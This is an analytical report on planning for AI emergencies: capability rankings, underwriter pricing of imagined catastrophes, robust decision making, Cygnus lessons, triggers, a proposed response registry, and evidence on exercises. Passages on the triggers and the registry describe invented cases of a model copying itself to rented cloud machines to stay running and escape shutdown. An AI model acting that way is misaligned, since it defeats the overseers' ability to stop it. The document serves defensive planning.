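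Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had a 90 percent chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only about 28 percent of the time. This is a strong reason not to acquire just a few of the capabilities and assume that they provide most of the protection. The ranking can also mislead, because a capability near the bottom of the list may still be essential to the response.

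Four of the 13 capabilities met a need in scenarios that threatened human survival but not in the global catastrophes one level below. All four involved containment, whether of computing power, models, AI systems in use or infrastructure. In one scenario about winning the race to AGI, none of the 13 was indispensable, so either the list lacks something important or an emergency response is the wrong tool for that problem.

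The team also compared its scenarios with the five in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*. Each of the team's scenarios could occur in at least two of those five, but only 14 percent fitted Slow Burn, in which progress stalls. The pilot therefore barely tests what a government would need if AI improved slowly.

Mengesha and colleagues rightly treat their ranking as tentative. They rated only a fifth of the capabilities, each at most twice, and the people who built the scenarios also did the rating. Rating all 65 capabilities in all 28 scenarios would mean 1,820 pairs, and thousands of judgments with several raters. Language models could do some of the work, and the team tried this, but it wants to check the models' ratings against experts' before relying on them. The pilot is better evidence that a small team can carry out the method than that the two top-ranked capabilities are the right priorities.

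### Keeping imagination and pricing apart

The pilot can't show how much a government should spend, because it includes neither probabilities nor dollar losses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to add both. One group would imagine AI catastrophes in detail, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and costly each would be.

Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on the same terrorism insurance program that RAND studied. In a 2024 request for data, insurers had to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Nothing like this had happened there. The request specified the amounts of explosive and cesium and the direction of the wind, and the insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damage, lost business and injured workers. They had to estimate only these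 losses, whereas Carpenter and colleagues propose asking for a probability as well.

They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. In each round, an agency would write a new story, which moves an event from the third group to the second. The underwriters would price it and update their estimates for real events. The agency would then combine the estimates and publish them with the story.

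In the simplest model, catastrophes of each kind occur at random, *λ* times a year on average, and cause an average loss *ξ*, so the expected yearly loss is *λξ*. If underwriters expect a certain attack once in 200 years and put the damage at $100 billion, the expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios might still think of the attack with probability *π*. If *π* is 20 percent, the analyst's estimate will on average include only $100 million of the $500 million, an error of (1 − *π*)*λξ* = $400 million.

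The proposal also tracks how much losses vary. A $1 billion loss every two years has the same yearly average as the attack, but a government could pay for it out of an ordinary budget.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the scenario writers apart from the underwriters mainly to guard against exaggeration. Someone who has spent a month working out how a $1 trillion catastrophe might unfold may come to think it has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year. That would make the expected loss $100 billion a year, perhaps enough to justify banning the technology. An underwriter who didn't help write the story might put the chance at 1 in 10,000, which reduces the expected loss to $100 million a year. The separation also frees the writers to include unlikely events, since someone else will judge how likely they are.

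But the process helps only if the underwriters have better judgment than the writers. If they are just as frightened, it can produce an alarming estimate that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided. The paper's formal argument assumes that underwriters make smaller errors as the imagined catastrophe gets larger. Their errors seem at least as likely to grow, because nobody has claims data on the largest catastrophes. Underwriters could also underestimate the risk by treating the worst loss in their records as the worst possible.

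The model also assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, and that an analyst who doesn't speculate can't estimate the imagined risks any better than the underwriters can. These assumptions largely guarantee that speculation will improve the estimate. If the underwriters share a bias, however, more rounds won't remove it. An agency could look for such a bias by giving the same story to two groups with different backgrounds, such as insurers and security researchers, and publishing both prices.

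The stories may be more useful than the prices. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include at least one point at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and attacks the New York subway. An early warning from the AI system could prompt security agencies to check laboratories for the necessary materials. Underwriters could price the story with and without that check, which would be worth having if it lowered the price by more than it cost. This would be a good way to compare two precautions even if both prices were too high by the same factor.

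The agency should keep writing stories as long as it expects the next one to be worth more than it costs, counting better estimates, new precautions and the value of keeping options open. Carpenter and colleagues note that real attacks may come in clusters, because one success can inspire or enable others. They also note that malicious people could learn from published stories and that a misaligned AI might choose a method nobody has written about, so they suggest keeping some stories secret. Their model leaves out gradual harms, so it would be a poor guide to harms like slowly rising unemployment.

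### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that the scores are invented, even when experts supply them. In the worked example, "prepare" scores 50 in the fast and dangerous future, which assumes that the warning comes in time. If it doesn't, the score could be much lower. Defenders can reply that the table makes it easy to find how wrong a score must be before the choice changes. "Prepare" keeps the smallest maximum regret unless its score in that future falls below 25. At exactly 25, it ties with "license now" on maximum regret and, if all four futures are equally likely, on the average as well. People can then argue about whether the warning might come late enough to push the score that low. This check works well for one doubtful score, but less well if many scores are wrong for the same reason, such as the experts' overconfidence in officials.

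Missing scenarios are harder to deal with. Suppose a foreign company releases a dangerous model that domestic licenses don't cover, and in this fifth future "wait" scores 0, "license now" 20 and "prepare" 30. "License now" no longer has the best worst case, which was the main argument for it. Worst-case rules are especially sensitive to missing scenarios because a single new one can change the recommendation. The defenders respond that analysts should keep looking for missing scenarios. Robust decision making includes a search for counterexamples to its own recommendations, and Mengesha and colleagues state which questions generated their scenarios so that others can see what they left out. Neither practice can prove that a set of scenarios is complete.

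Adding a policy to the comparison can also change the choice between the others, even if nobody wants the new one. Suppose someone proposes a ban that scores 20, 20, 40 and 95 in the original four futures. Its largest regret is 70, which is poor, and it has the lowest average score if the futures are equally likely. But its 95 raises the best score in the fast and dangerous future, which increases the largest regret of "prepare" from 15 to 45. The largest regret of "license now" stays at 35, so it becomes the winner. Analysts who use regret should therefore include only policies that the government could and might adopt.

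Mogensen and Thorstad make the deeper objection that a method meant to avoid probabilities may implicitly rely on them. Counting the scenarios in which a policy does acceptably well gives each scenario the same weight. They note that an early definition of robustness was mathematically equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely and counting each as either acceptable or not. They also found no guidance on how small a regret has to be to count as "small".

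When scenarios are weighted equally, splitting one into several can change which policy scores best. With four equally likely futures, "prepare" averages 65 and "license now" about 59. If an analyst who worries about danger replaces the fast and dangerous future with four versions of it (a cyberattack, a pandemic, a runaway model and a coup), each with the same scores as before, "license now" still averages about 59.3 over the seven scenarios, but "prepare" falls to about 58.6. The ranking reverses even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the policies or the world. Maximum regret isn't affected by this kind of duplication, which is a good reason to report it alongside any average or share.

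Mengesha and colleagues concede that leaving weights out of their pilot was itself a choice, and that the mix of scenarios then determines the weighting. They left weights out because adding them would bring back the forecasts they were trying to avoid. Analysts can also test a policy against many sets of probabilities and see how often it still does well. For AGI, Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend using forecasts to structure the scenarios rather than optimizing for a single estimate.

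Defenders of robust decision making also reply that its purpose is to show decision-makers a few important trade-offs, not to choose the best policy. This is a good answer as long as analysts present the results that way. A chart that ranks policies by the share of scenarios they pass will look like a recommendation to most ministers, regardless of the accompanying text.

The last major objection is that nobody has a trusted simulation of AI and society. The water agency's analysts knew roughly how rain fills an aquifer, but no one knows nearly as well how licensing would affect the race between AI companies, or how a society would react if AI took over most office work. A simulation would need rules for both, and any mistake in those rules would recur in every run, even if there were 10,000 of them.

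Robust decision making requires less of a model than forecasting does. Lempert and colleagues use models to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, which can be useful even if nobody knows which assumptions are true. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts could also build rival models, one in which licensing slows every company and another in which it drives some abroad, then look for policies that do acceptably in both.

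That reply is convincing for narrow problems whose parts people understand, such as whether a government can set up an office before the warning time runs out, but much less so for a simulation of the whole AI race, where two rival models could easily contain the same mistake. For a broad choice such as "license now" or "prepare", a small table of scores that people can debate openly is probably more useful than a large simulation, because a minister can point to the score of 50 and ask where it came from.

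## Turning findings into triggers and shared response plans

Even an exercise that goes well can change very little. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of the British government's response to a flu pandemic. They came from 13 government departments, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which plan for emergencies in their areas. The scenario began in the seventh week of an outbreak that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organizers drew 22 lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were insufficient for a severe pandemic. Yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that 14 of the 22 lessons had still not been fully implemented in June 2020, months after COVID-19 reached the country.

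### How the lessons of Cygnus got lost

When a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, nobody mentioned the main conclusion of Exercise Cygnus, that Britain's plans were insufficient. The ministers did agree that officials should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to limit transmission. These steps could have made up for weaknesses in Cygnus, which covered only flu and didn't test whether Britain could stop a virus early. But the officials who set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board that March left all three ideas out of its work plan.

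The board was short of staff and fell a year behind. The ministers' committee it reported to never met again. The board itself didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him. But planning for a surge in demand on health and social care was still incomplete in January 2020, even though Cygnus had raised the question of how much support care homes would need if hospitals freed beds by moving patients into them, as they planned to.

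Few outsiders could press for action. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums had taken part, and the Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report only after legal proceedings in 2020.

Ministers had a fair defense for moving the staff, since the UK had a set date for leaving the EU and nobody knew when the next pandemic would come. Two of them also told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the no-deal work left the government with thousands of extra staff it could redeploy against COVID-19. The Inquiry concluded, however, that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. It recommended that governments publish a report within three months of any emergency exercise and an action plan stating who will do what within six months of the exercise.

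Britain has only partly followed this advice. It held a much larger pandemic exercise, Pegasus, whose three core days ended on October 30, 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* used some early findings, but the government scheduled a recovery phase for 2026 and promised the full report only for that winter, more than a year after the core days. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), one member of the House of Lords warned that local forums lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. However, a public Cabinet Office dashboard now tracks what the government has done about the Inquiry's recommendations, which makes it harder for a board to stop meeting without anyone noticing.

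Six months is also a long time at the current pace of AI progress. Organizers of an AI exercise should probably aim for two weeks, and can meet that target by assigning each finding to someone before participants leave.

### From a finding to an obligation

Some findings need no trigger. If an official has no deputy, the ministry should appoint one now. A trigger is for measures that are too expensive or intrusive to take until conditions change, such as staffing an emergency desk day and night.

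To design triggers and response plans, an organizer can start with the assumption that failed in the exercise. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out a method in which planners list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan fails without them, and vulnerable to plausible events. For each of these, they choose signposts, shaping actions to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions in case it fails. In the shutdown exercise, a shaping action would be to make cloud providers check new customers more carefully, and a hedging action would be to lease spare computers for hospitals.

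A signpost still doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. Here is a complete entry for an invented finding:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | On a Saturday night, the shutdown order took 19 hours to reach an engineer who could carry it out |
| Failed assumption | No model can keep itself running on rented machines for long, so responding in office hours is fast enough |
| Signpost | Each month, the government's testing institute gives the most capable model it can access 20 chances to copy itself to a decoy cloud account and stay there for 24 hours |
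| Threshold | Four successes out of 20, or one real escape |
| Action | Within 60 days, open a 24-hour shutdown desk and lease standby computers for hospitals |
| Owner | The interior ministry's director of cyber response, with a named deputy |
| Legal authority | A law already in force lets the owner order domestic providers to suspend accounts |
| Money | $12 million a year, which the legislature has already approved for this purpose |
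| Review date | Every three months, and after any real escape |

The Cygnus follow-up had a board and a work plan, but it had too few staff, and nothing happened automatically when the board missed its deadline. In the example, the owner could have seven days after the threshold is crossed to cancel the action in writing and publish the reasons. Otherwise, the action goes ahead. This guards against neglect but still lets someone stop the desk from opening if the test that triggered it was faulty.

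The owner needs the power to act. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on early warnings of tipping points, stresses that even a skillful warning requires a decision-maker who can respond to it. It adds that the losses from acting, or from failing to act, often differ between groups. A ministry that doesn't bear the losses from a hospital outage may be too quick to order one, so hospitals should have a say in how the desk uses its power.

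Many of the best signposts rely on AI companies' internal data. For example, Sarma and colleagues would like to track how much AI speeds up AI research, but the most informative data, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, belong to the companies. They suggest that companies could share the data with regulators or independent evaluators through a trusted consortium. Without such access, a government may base a trigger on public models and miss a much more capable unreleased model.

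### Triggers that fire too easily or too late

Any threshold risks two errors. Suppose the desk is unnecessary if the model's true success rate is 5 percent and badly needed if it is 30 percent. Luck affects each monthly test, so the number of successes that the ministry requires makes a big difference:

| Successes needed out of 20 | Chance of a false alarm within a year, if the true rate is 5% | Average number of monthly tests before the trigger fires, if the true rate is 30% |
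|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 17% | 1.1 |
| 8 | Almost zero | 4.4 |

Suppose also that a false alarm wastes $6 million before the next review closes the desk, and that each month without a desk adds $10 million in expected losses once models are dangerous. Lowering the threshold from eight to four adds about $1 million in expected waste and saves about $33 million. Lowering it again to two adds nearly $5 million and saves only about $1 million. Four is therefore the best of the three, although different costs could change that. False alarms may also do harm beyond the wasted money, because a ministry that has opened the desk twice for nothing may hesitate the third time.

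The trigger can also come too late even if it fires on the first test. The desk takes 60 days to open, and models' time horizons would grow by almost half in that time at the rate METR reported in November 2026. The ministry should therefore set the threshold well below the level at which it would need the desk.

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want policymakers to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. If new models soon succeed in all 20 attempts, for example, the decoy test can no longer distinguish between them. And if AI develops very quickly, there may be little time to watch signposts. Sarma and colleagues conclude that this favors preparing for several scenarios now over waiting for clarity that may come too late.

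### The Scenario Response Registry

A good trigger in one ministry doesn't help much if everyone else's plans conflict with it. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI policy concentrates on preventing disasters and neglects how organizations would work together if prevention failed. The triggers in AI companies' safety frameworks mostly govern decisions inside one company. In a crisis, the company, its cloud provider and the government might learn only then what the others intend to do.

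Mengesha, who later led the capability-planning pilot, proposed a Scenario Response Registry in March 2026 to deal with this. It would work as follows:

1. An independent technical panel, whose members rotate, chooses a library of scenarios and sets the rules for auditing plans. A public authority maintains the library.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file a plan for each relevant scenario. The plan states what would trigger action, what the organization would do, and what resources it has committed.
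3. The registry dates the plans and puts them in a standard form so that people can compare them. It looks for gaps and overlaps and suggests improvements.
4. Drills and real incidents show where the scenarios and plans need to change.

Here are four invented filings for the scenario in which a model copies itself to a cloud provider's machines:

| Who files | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The provider confirms that the model is on its machines | Identify the accounts the model is using |
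| Cloud provider | The government issues an order | Search customers' accounts and suspend any that the model is using |
| Government agency | The developer identifies the accounts | Issue the order |
| Hospital | The provider gives six hours' notice | Move patient records to backup computers |

Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they fail because the developer waits for the provider, the provider for the agency, and the agency for the developer. Also, nobody has promised to warn the hospital. Someone reading all four filings could find both problems in a few minutes, and the agency could fix the first by ordering a search before it knows which accounts are involved.

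The scenario library could be widely available, but only the authority and the organizations involved would see the plans, so that an attacker couldn't learn exactly what sets off a response. Mengesha and colleagues add that allied countries could exchange scenario libraries fairly easily, because they describe threats without containing classified intelligence. The library would need regular updates. The US National Planning Scenarios were still shaping emergency planning long after the threats had changed.

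A company with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power, or the right to bid for government contracts. An organization could also put up a bond, which it would lose if its trigger fired and it failed to act. The registry would keep rescoring each organization's preparedness, and the score would affect how closely regulators audited the organization and how much capital it had to hold.

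Some of these rewards could backfire. A company might earn lighter regulation for a well-written plan that it can't carry out. Rewarding performance in a surprise drill would be safer. The panel should also set a minimum standard for triggers, or companies could protect their bonds by choosing triggers that would almost never fire.

### What the threshold experiments show

Part of the case for the registry comes from climate research. In experiments where nobody knows how much effort it will take to avoid a catastrophe, people often stop cooperating. Mengesha sees the same danger in AI, where companies disagree about how much risk is too much and can't see how others would respond. If they could see one another's plans, they might be more willing to act.

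Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested 500 students in Germany in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But if the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only a range, and a computer chose the number at random from that range after they finished buying. Before buying, the students pledged how many chips they would buy, and everyone in the group saw the pledges.

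The theory predicts cooperation only if the range is narrow. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, a net cost of €0.95. If the range is *W* chips wide, one more chip within it cuts the chance of disaster by 1/*W*, which is worth 15/*W* euros to the buyer. Buying it pays if

15/*W* ≥ 0.95, so *W* ≤ 15.8

The results fitted this well:

| Chips needed | Groups that avoided disaster | Students who kept their pledges |
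|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

Even in the widest range, the group would have gained by cooperating. In that range, an additional expensive chip was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer, so each student did better by letting others pay.

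This is a problem for the registry, because the students could see one another's plans and still failed. Seeing plans mainly helps people who already want to coordinate, like the developer, provider and agency that were all waiting for one another. It helps much less if someone gains by holding back, as Company B did when it refused to suspend its agents because it would lose ground to a rival. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that such cases need enforcement, like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In their game, a fine of more than €0.95 for each expensive chip a student pledged but didn't buy would have made keeping the pledge worthwhile, regardless of what the others did. So the bonds are probably more important to Mengesha's proposal than sharing plans.

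Other experiments are somewhat more encouraging. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that uncertainty did the most damage when players didn't know the odds either, which resembles the situation in AI. But groups coped better when members signaled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

A registry should also ask for new plans whenever the evidence changes, since last year's may be a poor guide. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a ten-round game in groups of five. When groups needed 150 tokens, 64 percent reached that total if they knew the number in advance and 28 percent if they knew only that it was between 100 and 200. When the expected number was 100, uncertainty didn't significantly reduce contributions.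 Players made pledges at the start and again halfway through, and only the second pledges predicted what groups would contribute.

These findings don't apply directly to AI companies, which deal with one another for years, face laws and public criticism, and have far more at stake than €15. The experiments are good evidence that voluntary promises can fail, but they can't show how often AI companies would break theirs.

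### Precedents in nuclear safety and public health

Mengesha points to existing systems that do parts of the same job. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so countries don't have to agree on terms during an emergency. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a set time. In the United States, each critical infrastructure sector has a designated agency that brings together the sector's owners and operators.

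These are good precedents for agreeing on definitions, deadlines and who calls the meeting, but weaker precedents for asking rival companies to file conditional plans backed by bonds. In Mengesha's account, none of them does this. These systems also developed over decades, and many countries still lack the capacity to do what the health regulations require. AI incidents may also be harder to classify. If a model copies itself to an outside computer but does nothing there, officials might disagree about whether it is an emergency.

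### Objections to the registry

The most obvious objection is that organizations will file plans and not follow them. Drills can expose a company that can't carry out its plan, but not one that would choose to ignore it. A bond helps only if the company expects to lose more by ignoring the plan than by following it. Suppose suspending its agents would cost a company $300 million. A $50 million bond wouldn't change its decision, and if the authority would detect only half of all failures to act, the bond would have to exceed $600 million. Few companies would volunteer to post that much, so the law would probably have to require it. Mengesha replies that organizations need time to learn, so it is better to start now with an imperfect system than to wait for a perfect one. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats a filed plan as proof of readiness.

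Companies and governments also have reasons to keep their plans secret. A trigger can reveal what a company thinks its models will soon be able to do, and vagueness is useful in negotiations with regulators. Restricted access and delayed publication would reduce this problem. The registry could also let a company file its trigger without disclosing how close its models are to reaching it. Rival countries are unlikely to share even that much, so Mengesha suggests starting within one country, between allies or in one industry, with procedures that others could join later.

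Starting small makes free riding easier. If three companies promise to pause after a serious incident and a fourth doesn't, the fourth gains customers whenever the others pause. Mengesha argues that partial coordination still reduces uncertainty among those who take part. This argument is convincing for sharing contact details or warnings, which help even if some companies stay out, but less convincing for pauses, because a single holdout could lead the others to give up. A government could limit free riding by buying AI only from companies that file plans.

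Someone also has to write the scenarios, maintain the signposts and check the plans. Mengesha warns that neglected signposts turn into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. The simplest version would need only a few scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises. Five scenarios and 12 organizations would produce at most 60 plans, which a small team could read, while the pilot's 28 scenarios and 50 organizations could produce as many as 1,400.

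Mengesha doesn't discuss competition law, which could be a serious obstacle. If rival AI companies tell one another when they would withdraw a product, regulators may suspect them of agreeing to limit supply. Companies could reduce the risk by filing their plans separately with the public authority and leaving out prices and release dates. The authority could then tell each company only what to fix in its own plan, such as its reliance on a provider that will wait for a government order. A joint promise to pause would be riskier, and companies would probably want the legislature to pass a narrow exemption before making such a promise.

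## How well the exercises work

*Scenario planning as organizational intervention* lists the benefits that advocates claim for scenario exercises, including better learning, a remedy for biased thinking, better strategic options and better-prepared organizations. There are four separate claims to assess: that exercises widen what people consider, improve their judgment, change what organizations do, and lead to better outcomes. In the shutdown exercise, officials might notice for the first time that hospitals use the same machines. They might then judge more accurately whether the order would work, the ministry might lease backup computers, and a real runaway model might do less harm. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next, and the evidence is generally weaker for later stages. Nearly all the evidence on AI exercises is the opinion of people who played or ran them.

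### What people consider

Some of the best evidence that scenarios widen people's thinking comes from freight transportation. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on workshops at three US transportation agencies, where experts judged real investments over a 30-year horizon. In one workshop, 27 experts chose a strategy for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings, before and after considering several scenarios. The share of choices that committed money to specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65 to 50 percent. The combined share for the two most flexible options rose from 20 to 34 percent. This suggests the experts took more possible futures seriously, although flexibility isn't always better. Much US infrastructure was in poor condition, and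 some experts may have thought it needed immediate work in any future.

The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. A day of talking to colleagues might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The statistical test also treated all 351 pairs of choices as independent, even though only 27 people made them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

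*Does playing the serious game B-SaFe! make citizens more aware* (2014) tested a board game about natural and man-made risks. It compared 28 students who played the game with a control group of 28 who only filled in questionnaires two weeks apart. The players became more aware of risks around them. But both groups looked for more information about natural risks, probably because the questionnaire had made them think about the subject. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the game with this increase.

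The material that participants see beforehand can also steer their thinking. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which seeing real but one-sided information about the business environment dramatically changed the scenarios that managers, executives and postgraduate students developed. An organizer who opens an AI exercise with a briefing on cyberattacks should therefore expect participants to worry about cyberattacks, and shouldn't report that worry as a finding of the exercise.

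Organizers can confirm a practical fault, such as an official without a deputy, without a psychology experiment. But no one seems to have tested whether an exercise finds more faults than the same people would find by reading the plan for two hours. An organizer could test this by planting ten faults in a plan, then giving it to four groups who play through a scenario and four who only read and discuss it. By luck alone, every exercise group would find more faults than every reading group only 1 time in 70.

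### Whether judgment improves

People who plan for the long term are often overconfident, so researchers have tested whether scenarios make them less confident. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) reported two experiments on the ranges that people put around their forecasts. MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's market share, and their ranges grew wider after they used scenarios, indicating less confidence. In 1996, however, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students who used one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts of quantities such as world population than a control group did.

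Meissner and Wulf (2013) found in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* that scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. Framing bias leads people to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. According to Phadnis and colleagues, however, the participants rated their own decisions, and people can rate a bad decision highly.

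| Study | Participants | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker, 1993 | MBA students | No | Wider ranges around forecasts |
| Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996 | Psychology undergraduates | Yes | More confidence in forecasts |
| Meissner and Wulf, 2013 | 252 graduate management students | Compared with traditional planning tools | Less framing bias and better self-rated decisions |
| Phadnis and colleagues, state transportation department | Invited experts, 343 pairs of judgments | No | 55% of judgments changed, with no significant overall change in confidence |
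| Phadnis and colleagues, ocean port | Invited experts, 285 pairs of judgments | No | 69% of judgments changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |

The experts changed their minds often, but the changes in confidence largely canceled out. The researchers also questioned them after a morning spent on only one scenario, assigned at random within each type of organization. At the port, when an investment suited the expert's scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgments became more favorable, compared with 47 percent across all investments. When an investment looked wasteful in that scenario, 69 percent became less favorable, compared with 53 percent overall. Yet the experts were judging what the port should do over the next 30 years, when any of the scenarios might happen. This is fairly good evidence that they anchored on one scenario, though their own votes determined which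 investments counted as useful or wasteful.

None of these studies shows that people judged the future more accurately. In an experiment on product demand that did measure accuracy, people given best-case and worst-case scenarios along with past sales made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions than people who saw only the sales figures. Those given scenarios tended to concentrate on the one that matched the latest figure and discount the other. This was a short-range task with useful data, so the result may have little bearing on decisions where past data are no guide.

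In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that when experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada, they found so many outcomes plausible that the probabilities they assigned added up to more than 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

One likely reason is that imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group tended to give a higher chance of winning to the candidate it had imagined as the winner. The effect can also reverse. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, people who tried to imagine having a disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to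 catch it. *MIT Sloan Management Review's Scenario Planning* notes a similar result from Schoemaker, that people who have to give reasons for extreme outcomes may find their own reasons implausible and narrow their ranges. A vague or implausible story about a runaway model could therefore make officials less worried about one.

Here is an invented example of how a session might change one participant's estimates of the worst AI incident in the coming year:

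| Worst incident | Before | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A runaway model | 10% | 30% | 22% |
| A serious cyberattack | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| Another serious accident | 20% | 25% | 19% |
| Nothing serious | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| Total | 100% | 135% | 100% |

Scaling the numbers fixes the total, but the estimated chance of a runaway model has still more than doubled. Some of the increase may be justified if the participant learned that cloud providers rarely check new customers, but not if the participant only heard a good story. The facilitator should therefore ask which new fact led to each large change.

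Schoemaker suggests that scenarios help by using one bias to offset another. A detailed story makes an unexpected future seem more likely, which counters people's overconfidence in the future they expect. This could help an official who is 95 percent sure that AI progress will slow down, but mislead one whose estimates are already sensible. But the most confident people may be the hardest to influence. At the port, experts who had been certain changed only 37 percent of their judgments after using one scenario, compared with 76 percent for everyone else. Part of that gap could be an artifact, because someone who is already certain in their support for an investment can't become more favorable.

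### What organizations do afterward

Shell's scenario planning is the method's most famous success, but Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, report that the company ignored its first scenarios, written around 1970. One of them anticipated the tripling of oil prices after the 1973 war in the Middle East. A small group of planners in London had written these scenarios without involving enough top leaders. Senior leaders took more ownership of later sets, which had much more influence even though they may have been less farsighted. An exercise's influence is therefore a poor measure of how good its scenarios are.

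Other organizations have had similar trouble. Managers at a US transportation company had lively discussions about electric trucks but were reluctant to present their scenarios to top executives, because the stories felt too speculative. Planners at a city water utility developed diverse scenarios, but most operational managers didn't know how to use them. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few people were interested.

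Schoemaker and Phadnis also describe a success at a chemical producer they call Alchemy, which tested its supply chain plans for Asia against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014, projects that worked in most of the scenarios had advanced smoothly, while the company was suspending those that suited only one. This is better evidence than a satisfied manager's recollection because it compares the advice with what the company did, but it doesn't show that Alchemy made more money than it would have without the scenarios. "How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions", in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, reports that a scenario about a deregulated, globalized market convinced the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. The article treats this as an anecdote and says that evidence of effects on executives' judgment is almost nonexistent.

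The evidence on final outcomes is weaker still. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may simply have more time and money for planning. They also point out that many things besides planning affect how a decision turns out. For example, a company that prepared badly could still do well if it never faced a crisis.

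An exercise can produce useful findings even if its scenario never happens. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, exposed a lack of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities. Both problems reappeared during the COVID-19 pandemic almost 20 years later. Identifying weaknesses didn't ensure that they were fixed, as Exercise Cygnus also showed in Britain.

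### Evidence from AI exercises

The team behind Intelligence Rising set out to measure the game's effects on players. *CSER's Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge research center where the game originated, says that the team surveys participants before and after exercises and that publications will follow shortly. In 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues described a study using surveys and interviews as still under way. No results appear to be public yet.

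The main evidence so far is the impressions of the three facilitators, who had completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They report that players' beliefs can change a lot, and that playing made transformative AI seem possible. Players usually worried first about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, then about catastrophic risks. But the AI in the game becomes more powerful as play continues, so players would have to pay more attention to catastrophe even if their beliefs about the real world stayed the same. Many players also worked in AI already or were training to, and all five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism community, whose members tend to know about AI risk.

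A survey might show that after the game, players expect faster AI progress, but the result would be hard to interpret. The designers made progress faster than their own median estimates to convince players that AI might advance sooner than they expected. A shift in that direction would show that the game is persuasive. The faster pace proved more accurate than the designers' estimates, so players who believed it were probably better prepared. This counts only weakly in the game's favor, because the designers chose the pace partly for its effect on players.

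The facilitators also became much more concerned about a race to advanced AI, particularly the danger that the country falling behind would start a war. The project can't validate this concern, because the same few people designed the race, judged the players' moves and interpreted the results. Forty-three games run this way are much weaker evidence than 43 independent studies. Axios was therefore wrong to report that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the games' limitations and want other teams to build their own games so that they can compare lessons.

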